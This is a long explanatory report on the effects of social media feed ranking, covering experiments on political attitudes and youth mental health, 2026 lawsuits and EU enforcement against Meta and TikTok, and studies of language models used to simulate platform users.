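The experiments on Facebook and X contradict each other less than their main findings suggest. Guess and colleagues, on Facebook, and Gauthier and colleagues, on X, both switched a ranking algorithm off, and neither found a change in political attitudes or affective polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues found a conservative shift only when they switched an algorithm on, which Guess and colleagues did not test.

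Studies in which people left a platform are consistent with the explanation that the accounts people follow affect their attitudes, since people who leave also stop seeing those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. A larger experiment in 2020 found slightly less support for Trump among people who left, but the result missed the threshold its researchers had set in advance.

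The platforms also differed in how much politics they showed. In 2020, politics made up about 13.5% of participants' Facebook feeds, compared with nearly half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected on X. Facebook's algorithm reduced political content relative to a chronological feed, while X's increased it, so "the effect of the algorithm" meant different things in the two studies. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests that X's algorithm promoted whatever drew the most engagement, which at that time and place happened to be conservative content. Promoting engagement could favour other views in another country.

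Results also depend on when a study runs and which opinions it measures. Most people have firm opinions about the parties in the last weeks of a presidential campaign. In the summer of 2023, many Americans may still have been making up their minds about the investigations into Trump, so new posts could influence them more. Gauthier and colleagues measured both kinds of opinion and found that views on policy and current events changed, while feelings about the parties did not.

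Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation, but Piccardi and colleagues did. The most plausible reason is that Piccardi and colleagues changed the exact content they suspected of affecting it, and changed it a lot. Switching to a chronological feed can have effects that cancel out. On Facebook, it reduced incivility but increased political and untrustworthy content. Timing may also have contributed. Milli and colleagues found that ranked tweets made readers feel worse about the other side immediately after reading them, and Piccardi and colleagues surveyed participants within a day of the last change to their feeds. If that feeling fades within days, it would show up in such surveys but might not in one taken weeks later.

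### What experiments on individuals cannot detect

All these experiments change some people's feeds and leave everyone else's the same. They measure how changing a person's feed affects that person, which may be very different from what would happen if a platform changed every feed.

Publishers and politicians write for the feed that most of their audience uses, as BuzzFeed and the Polish party did after Facebook's 2018 change. Posts written for ranked feeds therefore reach both groups in an experiment, which Milli and colleagues describe as a limitation of the Facebook experiment.

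A made-up example shows how much of ranking's effect an experiment could miss. Suppose hostile posts would make up 6% of all posts if every feed were chronological. Ranking rewards hostility, so people write more hostile posts, raising the share to 10%. Ranked feeds also select these posts slightly more often, so 12% of the posts they show are hostile, compared with 10% in chronological feeds. An experiment comparing the two feeds would find a difference of 2 percentage points. The full effect of ranking is 6 points, but the experiment misses 4 of them because they affect both groups equally.

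The error can also go the other way. If everyone had a chronological feed, publishers might post dozens of times a day to stay at the top. An experiment that gave chronological feeds to only a few participants would then make them look better than they would be for everyone.

Friends create a similar problem. Participants with chronological feeds see posts that friends with ranked feeds share after the algorithm shows them those posts. The control group's ranking algorithm therefore indirectly affects the chronological group too, which makes the two groups more alike. Iyer lists this among the reasons the researchers gave for finding no effect on polarisation.

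Ranking on X may also affect people who never use it. Belén Laspra, a philosopher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that only about 21% of US adults say they use X, but that journalists and politicians are very active there and carry its topics into newspapers and parliaments. If X's algorithm leads reporters to write more about immigration, people in both groups of an experiment will read those articles.

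Averages can hide harm that a small number of people cause. In Meta's data from 2020, about 60% of the political and social content that the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users saw from pages and groups came from untrustworthy sources. If a few hundred people across the country began to threaten election officials because of what they had read, a survey of several thousand volunteers would almost certainly miss it. The volunteers are also unusual. In the reshares experiment, only 1.3% of those who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and participants with ordinary feeds spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average active user.

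The results may also no longer apply. In discussing their own study, Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that platforms can change their algorithms without telling researchers. X has since rebuilt its ranking system. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025. The University of Technology Sydney article notes that the company could therefore no longer remove untrustworthy sources there in the way Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues tested.

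A null result for individuals is therefore weak evidence about a whole society, but this does not make it likely that ranking does great damage to public life. The conservative shift on X does not prove harm either. Someone who shares those views may welcome it, while others may object to a company being able to move opinions in any direction without users knowing.

Researchers could capture more of these effects by assigning whole networks of friends to the same feed, so that participants saw posts from people whose feeds were ranked the same way. This would still miss publishers and politicians who address a whole country. To include them, a platform would have to change its ranking in some countries but not others. Researchers would then have only a few countries to compare, each with its own elections and news, and could easily attribute the effects of a scandal to the change in ranking.

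## Compulsive use and harm to young people

Many users believe they use social media feeds more than is good for them. In thousands of lawsuits in the United States, plaintiffs accuse platforms of designing their products to make young people use them compulsively. Most of these lawsuits contain the word "addiction", but people use it to mean several different things.

### Heavy use, habit, self-control and addiction

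| | Meaning | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | A person spends many hours on a platform | Records of time spent |
| Habit | Using the platform today makes the person more inclined to use it later | Use stays lower after a temporary reason to cut down has ended |
| Self-control problem | A person uses the platform more than they planned or wanted to | The person chooses to restrict their own future use, or keeps exceeding their own plans |
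| Addiction | A person has lost control of their use and continues despite serious harm to their life | A clinical assessment of symptoms and impairment over months |

A student who spends four hours a day messaging friends in another country is a heavy user, but may have no wish to stop. Someone who opens Instagram whenever they wait for a lift has a habit, but it may do them very little harm. Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals recognises social media addiction as a disorder. The World Health Organization's manual does recognise gaming disorder, and researchers often adapt its criteria to social media. These include impaired control and continued gaming despite harm.

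Estimates of how many people are addicted to social media depend heavily on the method. The World Health Organization's European office reported in 2024 that 11% of adolescents in a survey of 44 countries showed signs of problematic social media use, up from 7% four years earlier. The survey's questionnaire can identify people who may need help but can't diagnose them. *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (Anderson and Wood, 2025) found that 18% of adult Instagram users in a US sample thought they were at least somewhat addicted, while only about 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Most of those who thought they were addicted probably had strong habits instead.

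### Experiments on habit and self-control

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) tested for habits and self-control problems separately. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to cut down, and this group reduced its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The group still used the apps 19 minutes less per day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, as one would expect if use is habit-forming.

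The researchers also gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on their future use, but did not pay them to use it. Over twelve weeks, this reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People who are content with how much they use an app have little reason to restrict themselves, so the reduction is good evidence of a self-control problem. Participants also tended to underestimate how much they would use the apps.

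Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This figure depends on the assumptions of their economic model and is almost twice the reduction that the tool achieved. The experiment took place in spring 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home. Adults who volunteer for a study of screen time may also be unusually unhappy with theirs. Still, the two results together indicate a large self-control problem, not just enjoyment.

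### Paying people to stop

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, describes the 2018 experiment that reduced political polarisation. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group of US Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, much of which people spent offline, alone or with friends and family. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, but they knew less about the news. Several weeks after the payments ended, they still used Facebook over a fifth less than the comparison group.

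A much larger experiment before the 2020 election, with more than 35,000 participants, found smaller effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. The Instagram effect seemed to be largest among women under 25, and the Facebook effect among people over 35.

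People who stop using a platform know they have stopped, and no experiment of this kind can give them a placebo. If they expect to feel better, they may report feeling better. On the other hand, everyone else stays on the platform, so a person who leaves may miss invitations and conversations.

In the 2018 experiment, the typical user wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, even though leaving slightly improved people's well-being. Some of this money may have compensated for losing things that a well-being survey misses, such as news and contact with distant relatives. Users may also have failed to foresee that they would feel better, or their impulsive and reflective selves may have been in conflict, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Another possible explanation requires no lack of self-control.

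### Users who would prefer that nobody used the platform

A student may use TikTok because all their friends do, yet wish none of them did. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) call this a collective trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked more than 1,000 US college students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks, with real payments at stake. They then asked how much students would value a deactivation that also covered the other students at their university.

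| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users needed to leave while others stayed | $59 | $47 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave, including themselves | $28 | $10 |
| Share of users who were worse off because the platform existed | 64% | 48% |

A TikTok user would lose $59 of value by leaving alone, but gain $28 by leaving with everyone else. The $87 difference is the cost of being left out. An economist who looked only at the $59 loss would conclude that TikTok makes its users much better off.

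These results are stronger evidence than complaints in an opinion poll, because money was at stake. But leaving with everyone else was an unfamiliar option, and students may have struggled to price it or may have wanted to appear to disapprove of TikTok. The averages also don't show that about a third of TikTok users benefited from its existence. College students who share a campus probably depend more on each other's choices than most adults do.

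A collective trap and a self-control problem need different remedies. A daily limit can help someone who scrolls for longer than they intended, but it does little for someone who would gladly leave if their friends did too. That person may need a rule that applies to the whole group.

### The dispute over adolescent mental health

Most of these experiments studied adults. The argument about teenagers relies mainly on surveys of their screen use and mental health, and researchers disagree about how to interpret the results.

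Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents. They ran every reasonable version of the analysis, to avoid picking one for its striking result. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) replied, in *Specification curve analysis shows that social media use is linked to poor mental health, especially among girls*, that this figure combined social media with television and other technology, and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, they found links of roughly 0.1 to 0.25, depending on the data.

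Even the larger figures do not show what causes what. Unhappy teenagers may turn to social media, or bullying at school may cause both depression and more time online. Studies that follow the same people for years can help, but their findings conflict. Heffer and colleagues (2019) found that social media use did not predict later depressive symptoms, but that depressive symptoms predicted later use among adolescent girls. Nagata and colleagues (2025), who followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten, found the reverse, with increases in a child's use coming before increases in depressive symptoms.

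Only a few experiments have included minors. In a Danish trial with 89 families, Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024) had parents and children reduce their leisure screen time to three hours a week for two weeks. The children's emotional and behavioural difficulties fell by about half a standard deviation, a large effect. However, the parents who reported these difficulties knew which group their family was in, and the families gave up almost all leisure screen use, not just social media. Experiments with slightly older people give mixed results. Ferguson (2025) combined 27 experiments on social media and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch object that such averages include breaks of a day or less, when people may mostly notice what they are missing, and that longer breaks show clearer benefits.

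*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) uses Facebook's gradual rollout to US colleges between 2004 and 2006 to compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received it with changes at colleges still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, an estimate that includes effects on students who did not join. Ranking was probably not the cause, because Facebook did not launch its News Feed until September 2006. The researchers think the most likely reason is that students compared themselves unfavourably with other students. A modern feed could make such comparisons more frequent, or replace them with videos from strangers, so the result can't be applied directly to teenagers on Instagram today.

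In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. This conclusion leaves open the possibility that it harms some of them. Suppose social media worsens the mental health of one teenager in 50 by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest. The average effect would be 0.02 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect it reliably. No experiment on teenagers has come close to that size. This calculation is not evidence that such a minority exists, however. To find out, researchers would have to identify the vulnerable teenagers in advance and study them directly.

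### Research inside the companies

Platforms have better data than outside researchers, and litigation has made some of it public. Reuters reported in November 2025 on court filings about Project Mercury, a study that Meta began in 2020. According to the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs say Meta buried evidence that its product causes harm. Meta says it stopped the project because the method was flawed. The reported effects are in the same direction as those in the academic deactivation experiments, and in both cases participants' expectations may have influenced their answers.

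Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, testified in August 2026 that other internal studies showed young users having harmful experiences much more often than the company admitted publicly, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Such studies can show that a company knew of a problem and misled people about it, but not how much an experience affected a teenager's mental health.

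More documents may follow. *Meta's 'Privilege Abuse' Warrants Sanctions, MDL Judge Told* (Clough, 2026) reports that plaintiffs asked a federal judge in November to punish Meta for withholding tens of thousands of documents as confidential legal communications. Meta produced them only after the court ordered a review.

### The court record

Young people and their families, school districts and state governments have sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap. Thousands of similar cases are pending, so courts try a few first, known as bellwethers, to help both sides estimate what the rest are worth.

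K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube, in Los Angeles, was the first of these cases to reach a jury. It was brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. On 25 March 2026, the jury found both companies negligent, assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility, and awarded her $6 million, including punitive damages. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports, and Meta appealed in July.

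No other individual's case has reached a verdict since. A Florida teenager, R.K.C., settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claim against Meta days before trial. *Florida teen drops addiction case against Meta ahead of second ‘bellwether’ trial* (Duffy, 2026) reports that Meta said it had paid him nothing, while his lawyers cited his concerns about a gruelling trial. Two more teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., began using YouTube as early as age three, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). They settled with all four companies, Snap last, during jury selection in November. The next bellwether trials should begin in March 2027, according to Cybernews' *Snap settles teen harm lawsuit over Snapchat’s addictive features*.

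School districts want money for counsellors and other costs. Breathitt County in Kentucky, whose case was a test for more than 1,200 others, sought over $60 million. AFP's *Social Media Giants Paid $27m In US School Lawsuit Settlement* (2026) reports that the four companies settled for about $27 million without admitting wrongdoing. In November, NTV's *YouTube'dan öğrenci bağımlılığı davalarında 3 milyar dolarlık uzlaşma* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that YouTube had agreed in principle to pay school districts about $3 billion. The judge and most of the districts would still have to accept the deal.

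Another district, Huntington Beach in California, sued the four companies on 25 November under a law against organised crime that allows triple damages. Infobae's *Un distrito escolar de California demandó a Meta, Snap, TikTok y Google* (2026) says the district accuses them of jointly working to addict teenagers, partly by sharing research and using the same features. No court has tested these claims.

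New Mexico's case against Meta concerned both harm to children's mental health and sexual exploitation by adults who found children through Meta's platforms. In March 2026, a jury decided that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection laws and ordered it to pay $375 million. This sum can't be used to measure the harm from compulsive use, because the exploitation claims were a major part of the case. Changing how a feed ranks videos would also do little to stop adults from messaging children.

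In August, the judge in New Mexico found that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million. Education Week's *Court Orders Social Media Giant Meta to Pay $567M* (2026) reports that $420 million of this is for treating young people. The two awards together equal about six days of Meta's 2025 profit. Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million* reports that the judge also limited teenagers in the state to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, about three hours a day, and required Meta to pause their notifications at night and during school. Meta said it would appeal. In October, a separate New Mexico case about privacy and hate speech led to a $25 billion penalty against Meta.

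The largest case about young users opened in federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026. A coalition of states accused Meta of designing addictive features, hiding the risks and illegally collecting data about children under 13. Meta denied this but settled on 26 August, agreeing to pay up to $17 billion over ten years ($18 billion in some reports). The judge approved the settlement within hours, so the court did not decide the case.

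California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the changes for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., which also needs a parent to lift it
- no notifications by default at night or during school hours
- no display of the number of likes
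- the option of a feed without personalised ranking

Defaults matter because few teenagers choose restrictions for themselves. At the trial, the states said very few had used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, although the company had praised it in public. The settlement also partly addresses the collective trap. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block grows to nine hours. Fewer of a teenager's friends would then be online without them, and switching to one of those apps would not avoid the restrictions.

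### What a verdict shows about causation

A jury in a civil case decides whether a claim is more likely true than not, and in California nine of the twelve jurors are enough for a verdict. For a company to be liable for negligence there, its conduct must have been a substantial factor in causing the harm, but need not have been the only or main cause. The K.G.M. verdict therefore means that at least nine jurors, after hearing both sides' experts, thought negligence by Meta and YouTube was probably a substantial factor in causing one woman's problems.

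The verdict is compatible with a tiny average effect, because K.G.M. could be among a small share of teenagers, say one in 50, whom social media seriously harms. It doesn't show how many others are harmed, or that social media explains a rise in depression across a country. Lawyers also choose cases they hope to win, so plaintiffs whose cases reach trial are not typical users. Punitive damages are not further evidence of causation, because they punish a company's conduct.

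Jurors see evidence that researchers lack, such as private company documents and one person's detailed medical history. But neither jurors nor expert witnesses can observe how that person would have fared without Instagram. A second jury could reasonably reach a different conclusion from the same facts. Settlements are even weaker evidence, because a company may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial it expects to win.

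### Liability for design and liability for speech

Platforms have argued that these lawsuits punish them for what their users say. Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, generally protects websites from liability for content that users post, and the First Amendment protects publishers' editorial choices. Critics of the lawsuits add that a design harms no one by itself, since endless scroll would keep few teenagers awake if the posts were dull. If an app is harmful only because its videos are upsetting or hard to resist, they argue, a jury that penalises the scroll is penalising the videos. A cautious company might then remove lawful posts about depression or eating disorders, including posts that help people recover.

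The plaintiffs reply that they are suing over the companies' own decisions. For example, a notification at 2 a.m. wakes a child regardless of its content, and a company can stop sending it without removing any posts. US courts have accepted versions of this argument. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving, because the claim did not depend on what anyone had posted. In August 2026, an appeals court allowed more than 3,000 lawsuits against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap to proceed despite their Section 230 defence (Mion, 2026, *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits*).

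This reply is convincing for notifications, time limits and like counts, but less so for ranking, because the purpose of a ranking system is to select which posts people see. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the US Supreme Court treated some selection of posts as protected expression, but left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A feed that ranks purely by predicted engagement may therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one that applies an editor's standards.

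The judge in New Mexico was more cautious than the plaintiffs had hoped. He restricted total time, notifications and like counts, but said Section 230 and the First Amendment prevented him from ordering changes to Meta's algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay (Source NM, *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws*, 2026). K.D.B. and many other plaintiffs blame infinite scroll and autoplay, among other features, for their compulsive use. Until higher courts decide which features count as design and which as speech, companies may owe damages for features that a judge would not order them to remove.

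### European action on addictive design

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission, which enforces the law, can therefore act without proving that a platform made a particular person ill. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission objected to features such as infinite scroll, which could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram. A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company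 can still answer, though some headlines described the July one as an order to disable autoplay and infinite scroll.

In November the Commission turned to ranking, with a preliminary finding about TikTok's For You feed. It is concerned that a user who watches videos about sadness or weight loss receives more of them, which may worsen depression or an eating disorder. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission also believes that TikTok gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something, and suggests that TikTok rely more on those requests and stop using viewing time as a signal. TikTok told Reuters that the findings were inaccurate and that it gives users direct control, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

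If the Commission is right about the weights, TikTok's feed puts revealed preference above stated preference in the cases where the two are most likely to conflict. A teenager with an eating disorder may watch every dieting video to the end but also press "not interested" because the videos make things worse. Dropping viewing time would stop the feed from treating watching to the end as a request for more. But most users rarely press any button, so TikTok would know much less about what they want and might rely more on likes or on whatever is popular. The Commission could ask TikTok to test the change on a random group of users first and measure how often vulnerable users still see such videos.

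## Language models as stand-ins for users

If a platform tested a new ranking rule on teenagers with eating disorders, it would expose some of them to a feed that might harm them. It could first try the rule on a user simulator, a model that stands in for a person by predicting or imitating how they would act. Developers increasingly build simulators from language models, which can read a description of almost any situation and write almost any response.

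Simulators also help when a company has no records, as with a feed that nobody has used yet, or when real tests are expensive. An advertiser or a political campaign can try hundreds of versions of a message on simulated people before showing any to real people. Researchers test policies the same way. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which uses simulated adults to assess Canada's AI strategy, lists earlier simulations of a universal basic income and of campaigns against vaccine hesitancy.

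### What a simulator predicts

A simulator usually receives a profile of a person, a record of their past actions and a description of their current situation, such as the video on their screen. It then predicts the person's next action, which might be a like, 40 seconds of viewing or an angry message to a shop. X's ranking model does a narrow version of this task when it estimates how likely a user is to take each action.

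People may want to learn from a simulator what a person will do, what the person would endorse on reflection, or what is good for the person. A simulator can predict the person's behaviour perfectly without providing any information about what they would endorse or what is good for them.

Suppose two people watch the same shopping livestreams, and each buys something in one stream out of twenty. One is happy with the purchases, while the other regrets them and wants to stop. If their profiles and records look the same, a perfect simulator correctly predicts a 5% chance of a purchase for both. Its predictions cannot distinguish the person who would want more livestreams from the one who would not, and more training on purchases would not help. Whether the purchases are good for either person also depends on facts such as their debts, which they might not mention even when asked what they want.

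What people do, what they would endorse and what is good for them often coincide, since people do many things they endorse. But a developer has to test for each one separately. The developer can test predictions of what people do against records of their behaviour. Testing predictions of what they would endorse requires their own considered answers, and testing claims about what is good for them requires a measure of how they fare afterwards.

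### OmniBehavior

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu et al., 2026) tested how well language models predict what people do. Its benchmark, OmniBehavior, contains 2.12 million interactions by 200 Kuaishou users from September to November 2025. The research team, which included Kuaishou employees, grouped users by age, gender, activity and interests, and picked a typical user from each group. The records cover short videos, livestreams, advertisements, shopping and searches, and include 22 kinds of action.

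The researchers gave each model a user's profile, history and current situation, and had it predict the user's response in 6,000 cases. Users responded in only 7–15% of cases, so a model that always predicted "no" would usually be right and completely useless. To avoid rewarding this, the team used the F1 score for yes-or-no actions such as likes:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

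Precision is the share of predicted likes that really happened, and recall is the share of real likes that the model predicted. These are the F1 scores for actions on short videos:

| Predictor | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guesses at the true rate | about 9 |
| Always "yes" | about 16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.1 |
| Three human annotators, on a sample of cases | 50.2 |

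Most models scored below 40% on such actions throughout the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score of any model, 44.55, compared with 56.11 for the human annotators. The overall score is an average of six measures, not the percentage of actions predicted correctly. Four of the measures are F1 scores, and the other two rate predictions of viewing time and of messages to customer service. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

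The models did learn something about individuals. Qwen3-235B scored 26% with a user's own history, but only 12% with no history or with someone else's. However, longer histories did not reliably improve predictions, perhaps partly because the relevant evidence is scattered. Chen and colleagues traced the paths of events that preceded 180 purchases and similar decisions, and more than 80% of these paths crossed several parts of the app. A language model proposed the paths and people checked them, but a plausible path does not prove that the earlier events caused the decision.

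The simulated users also differed from real users in three systematic ways:

- **Too much activity.** Real users responded positively less than 10% of the time, and models such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash overestimated engagement by 40–60%.
- **Too little difference between people.** The team described each user's behaviour by 19 rates, such as how often they liked or shared. For real users, the typical distance between one person's behaviour at different times was 0.29 of the distance between different people. For simulated users it was 0.7 to 0.87, so they differed from each other only slightly more than each differed from itself.
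- **Too much politeness.** Real customers often wrote angry messages with words such as "refund", "fake" and "hurry up". Simulated customers preferred "could you" and "may I ask".

Chen and colleagues attribute the politeness partly to the training that aligns chatbots with human preferences. They measured it only in customer-service conversations, so it may be weaker elsewhere. But they had removed hate speech and other harmful material from the records, which probably made the real users look more polite than they were.

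### How a simulator can approve a feed that users dislike

These biases matter less if they affect every feed equally. If a simulator overestimated every action by 50%, including complaints, every ranking score would rise by 50% and the better feed would still score higher. But a simulator that overestimates approval and underestimates annoyance can rank the worse feed higher.

In this made-up example, a company compares its current feed with a new one that provokes more arguments. It applies X's August weights to three actions: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −43.2 for "not interested". The simulator overestimates likes and replies by 50% and predicts only a quarter of the times that users press "not interested".

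| | Current feed | New feed |
|---|---|---|
| Real chance of a like | 6% | 6% |
| Real chance of a reply | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Real chance of "not interested" | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Average score with real users | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| Average score with simulated users | 0.077 | 0.136 |

Real users press "not interested" four times as often with the new feed as with the old one, and the new feed scores lower. With simulated users it scores much higher, so the company launches it. The simulated users are too active and show too little annoyance, and either error alone would have reversed the result. The new feed would win by 0.071 to 0.061 if only the activity were wrong, and by 0.083 to 0.050 if only the annoyance were wrong.

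Even a simulator with accurate averages could mislead the company if it made its simulated users too similar. Suppose 5% of real users would hate the new feed enough to delete the app, while everyone else would like it slightly more than the old one. A thousand simulated users who all resemble the average would report a small improvement, and none of them would delete the app.

### Predicting what users write and when they stay silent

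A comment reveals more about a person than a like, and is harder to predict. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) gave three small language models up to 29 of a user's past replies and had them write the next one. The test covered 650 users in each of three languages, using posts from X in English and German and comments from a news site in Luxembourgish.

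The researchers compared each predicted reply with the real one using embedding distance. This method turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives a distance from 0, for the closest match, to 2. These are the results for one model, Llama 3.1, in English:

| What the model knew about the user | Before extra training | After training on other users' replies |
|---|---|---|
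| Nothing | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| A biography written by another model | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| Past replies | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Both | 0.420 | 0.397 |

Before the extra training, past replies were much more useful than a biography. A model given only the biography wrote replies almost five times too long. This is a problem for studies that describe each simulated person in a few words, such as "a conservative voter", and assume the model will fill in the rest correctly.

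The extra training helped most when the model had no information about the user, bringing it to 0.418, nearly as close as a model with full information. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what replies on X generally look like, and comparatively little from learning about the individual. Such a model can write a convincing comment that the user would never have written. For example, when someone complained about a meeting that could have been an email, the real user laughed and sympathised, but the trained model replied that the person should be grateful to have a job.

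In Luxembourgish, the training brought the replies close to the right length but moved them further from the real ones in meaning. Schwager and colleagues suggest that larger models might avoid this. They used only automatic measures, which can miss a wrong tone.

In Qiang's (2025) *Emotion Diffusion in Real and Simulated Social Graphs*, a language model wrote 31 replies that were supposed to be neutral, but a classifier judged 26 of them positive, and almost every reply in the next round was positive too. This agrees with the politeness in OmniBehavior, but it is weak evidence because the experiment was small and a classifier may mistake ordinary courtesy for positive emotion. Qiang also reports that the simulated conversations lacked the loops and recurring participants of real Reddit discussions. This was inevitable because the simulation consisted of 100 separate chains in which no user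 appeared twice.

Training on much more data from real users can produce better simulators. For *PsyMemBehav*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 5.57 million actions by 5,862 users of Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter. Their simulator selects the post or comment a user will respond to, then the type of response, then the words. Its responses scored 59.7 for quality, compared with 54.3 for GPT-5.4, a much more general model. The profiles it uses to predict actions include Schwartz's values, but a language model inferred these from each user's past behaviour, and the researchers warn that they are not validated measurements. The simulator's accuracy does not show that users would recognise the values as their own.

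The data contain only occasions when users responded to a post, so the simulator never has to predict that a user will scroll past. Most users ignore most posts, and a company testing a feed needs to know which posts they will ignore, but it can't learn this from a simulator that always responds.

Silent users are also difficult to simulate because people who rarely post or react leave too little evidence for a language model to work with, as Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Integrating LLM and Diffusion-Based Agents for Social Simulation*. Simulating everyone is expensive too, since thousands of users and thousands of posts require millions of predictions. Their system simulates only a small group, chosen for its position in the network, and uses a cheaper model of how posts spread to predict everyone else's behaviour. It was more accurate than simulating the whole population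 and cut the cost of running the language model by 83% to 99.9%. If someone in the small group has too little history, the system predicts by default that they will do nothing. This is a reasonable guess about their behaviour, but a company could easily misread it as indifference to the feed.

### Simulated people based on long interviews

Simulators are more accurate when they have more information about a person than a log of clicks. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. Participants then answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five psychological experiments. For each participant, the researchers gave a language model the interview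 transcript and had it answer the same questions as that person would.

People often quote the result from the first version of the study, which *Conditional Endorsement* repeats: the simulated people matched participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as participants matched their own answers two weeks later. The current version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, reports these results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes:

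| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75% on the same scale as the widely cited 85%. The interview does improve on this, but by much less than 85% suggests. The table also shows that simulations based only on demographic facts, as many are, do hardly better than treating everyone as the same person.

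Richer information did not help to predict choices in the economic games, which included the prisoner's dilemma and a game about sharing money with a stranger. The average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographic facts alone, and 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. The simulated people made more self-interested choices than real people. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how this affects their choices when money or reputation is at stake. A simulator can therefore improve at predicting stated attitudes without improving at predicting behaviour. Similarly, a model that predicts purchases well may not predict regret.

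The simulated people also gave less varied answers than the real ones, and their attitudes matched their ideology more closely. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for participants, 0.38 for simulations based on interviews and surveys, and 0.57 for simulations based on demographic facts alone.

Across the five experiments, the best simulations ranked the effects by size nearly correctly, with a correlation of 0.92, but typically exaggerated them almost fivefold. In one experiment that had no detectable effect on real people, simulations based on demographic facts showed a clear effect. Such simulations may help a company choose between two messages, but they cannot reliably show whether either works. Five experiments are too few to establish how often simulations will rank effects correctly.

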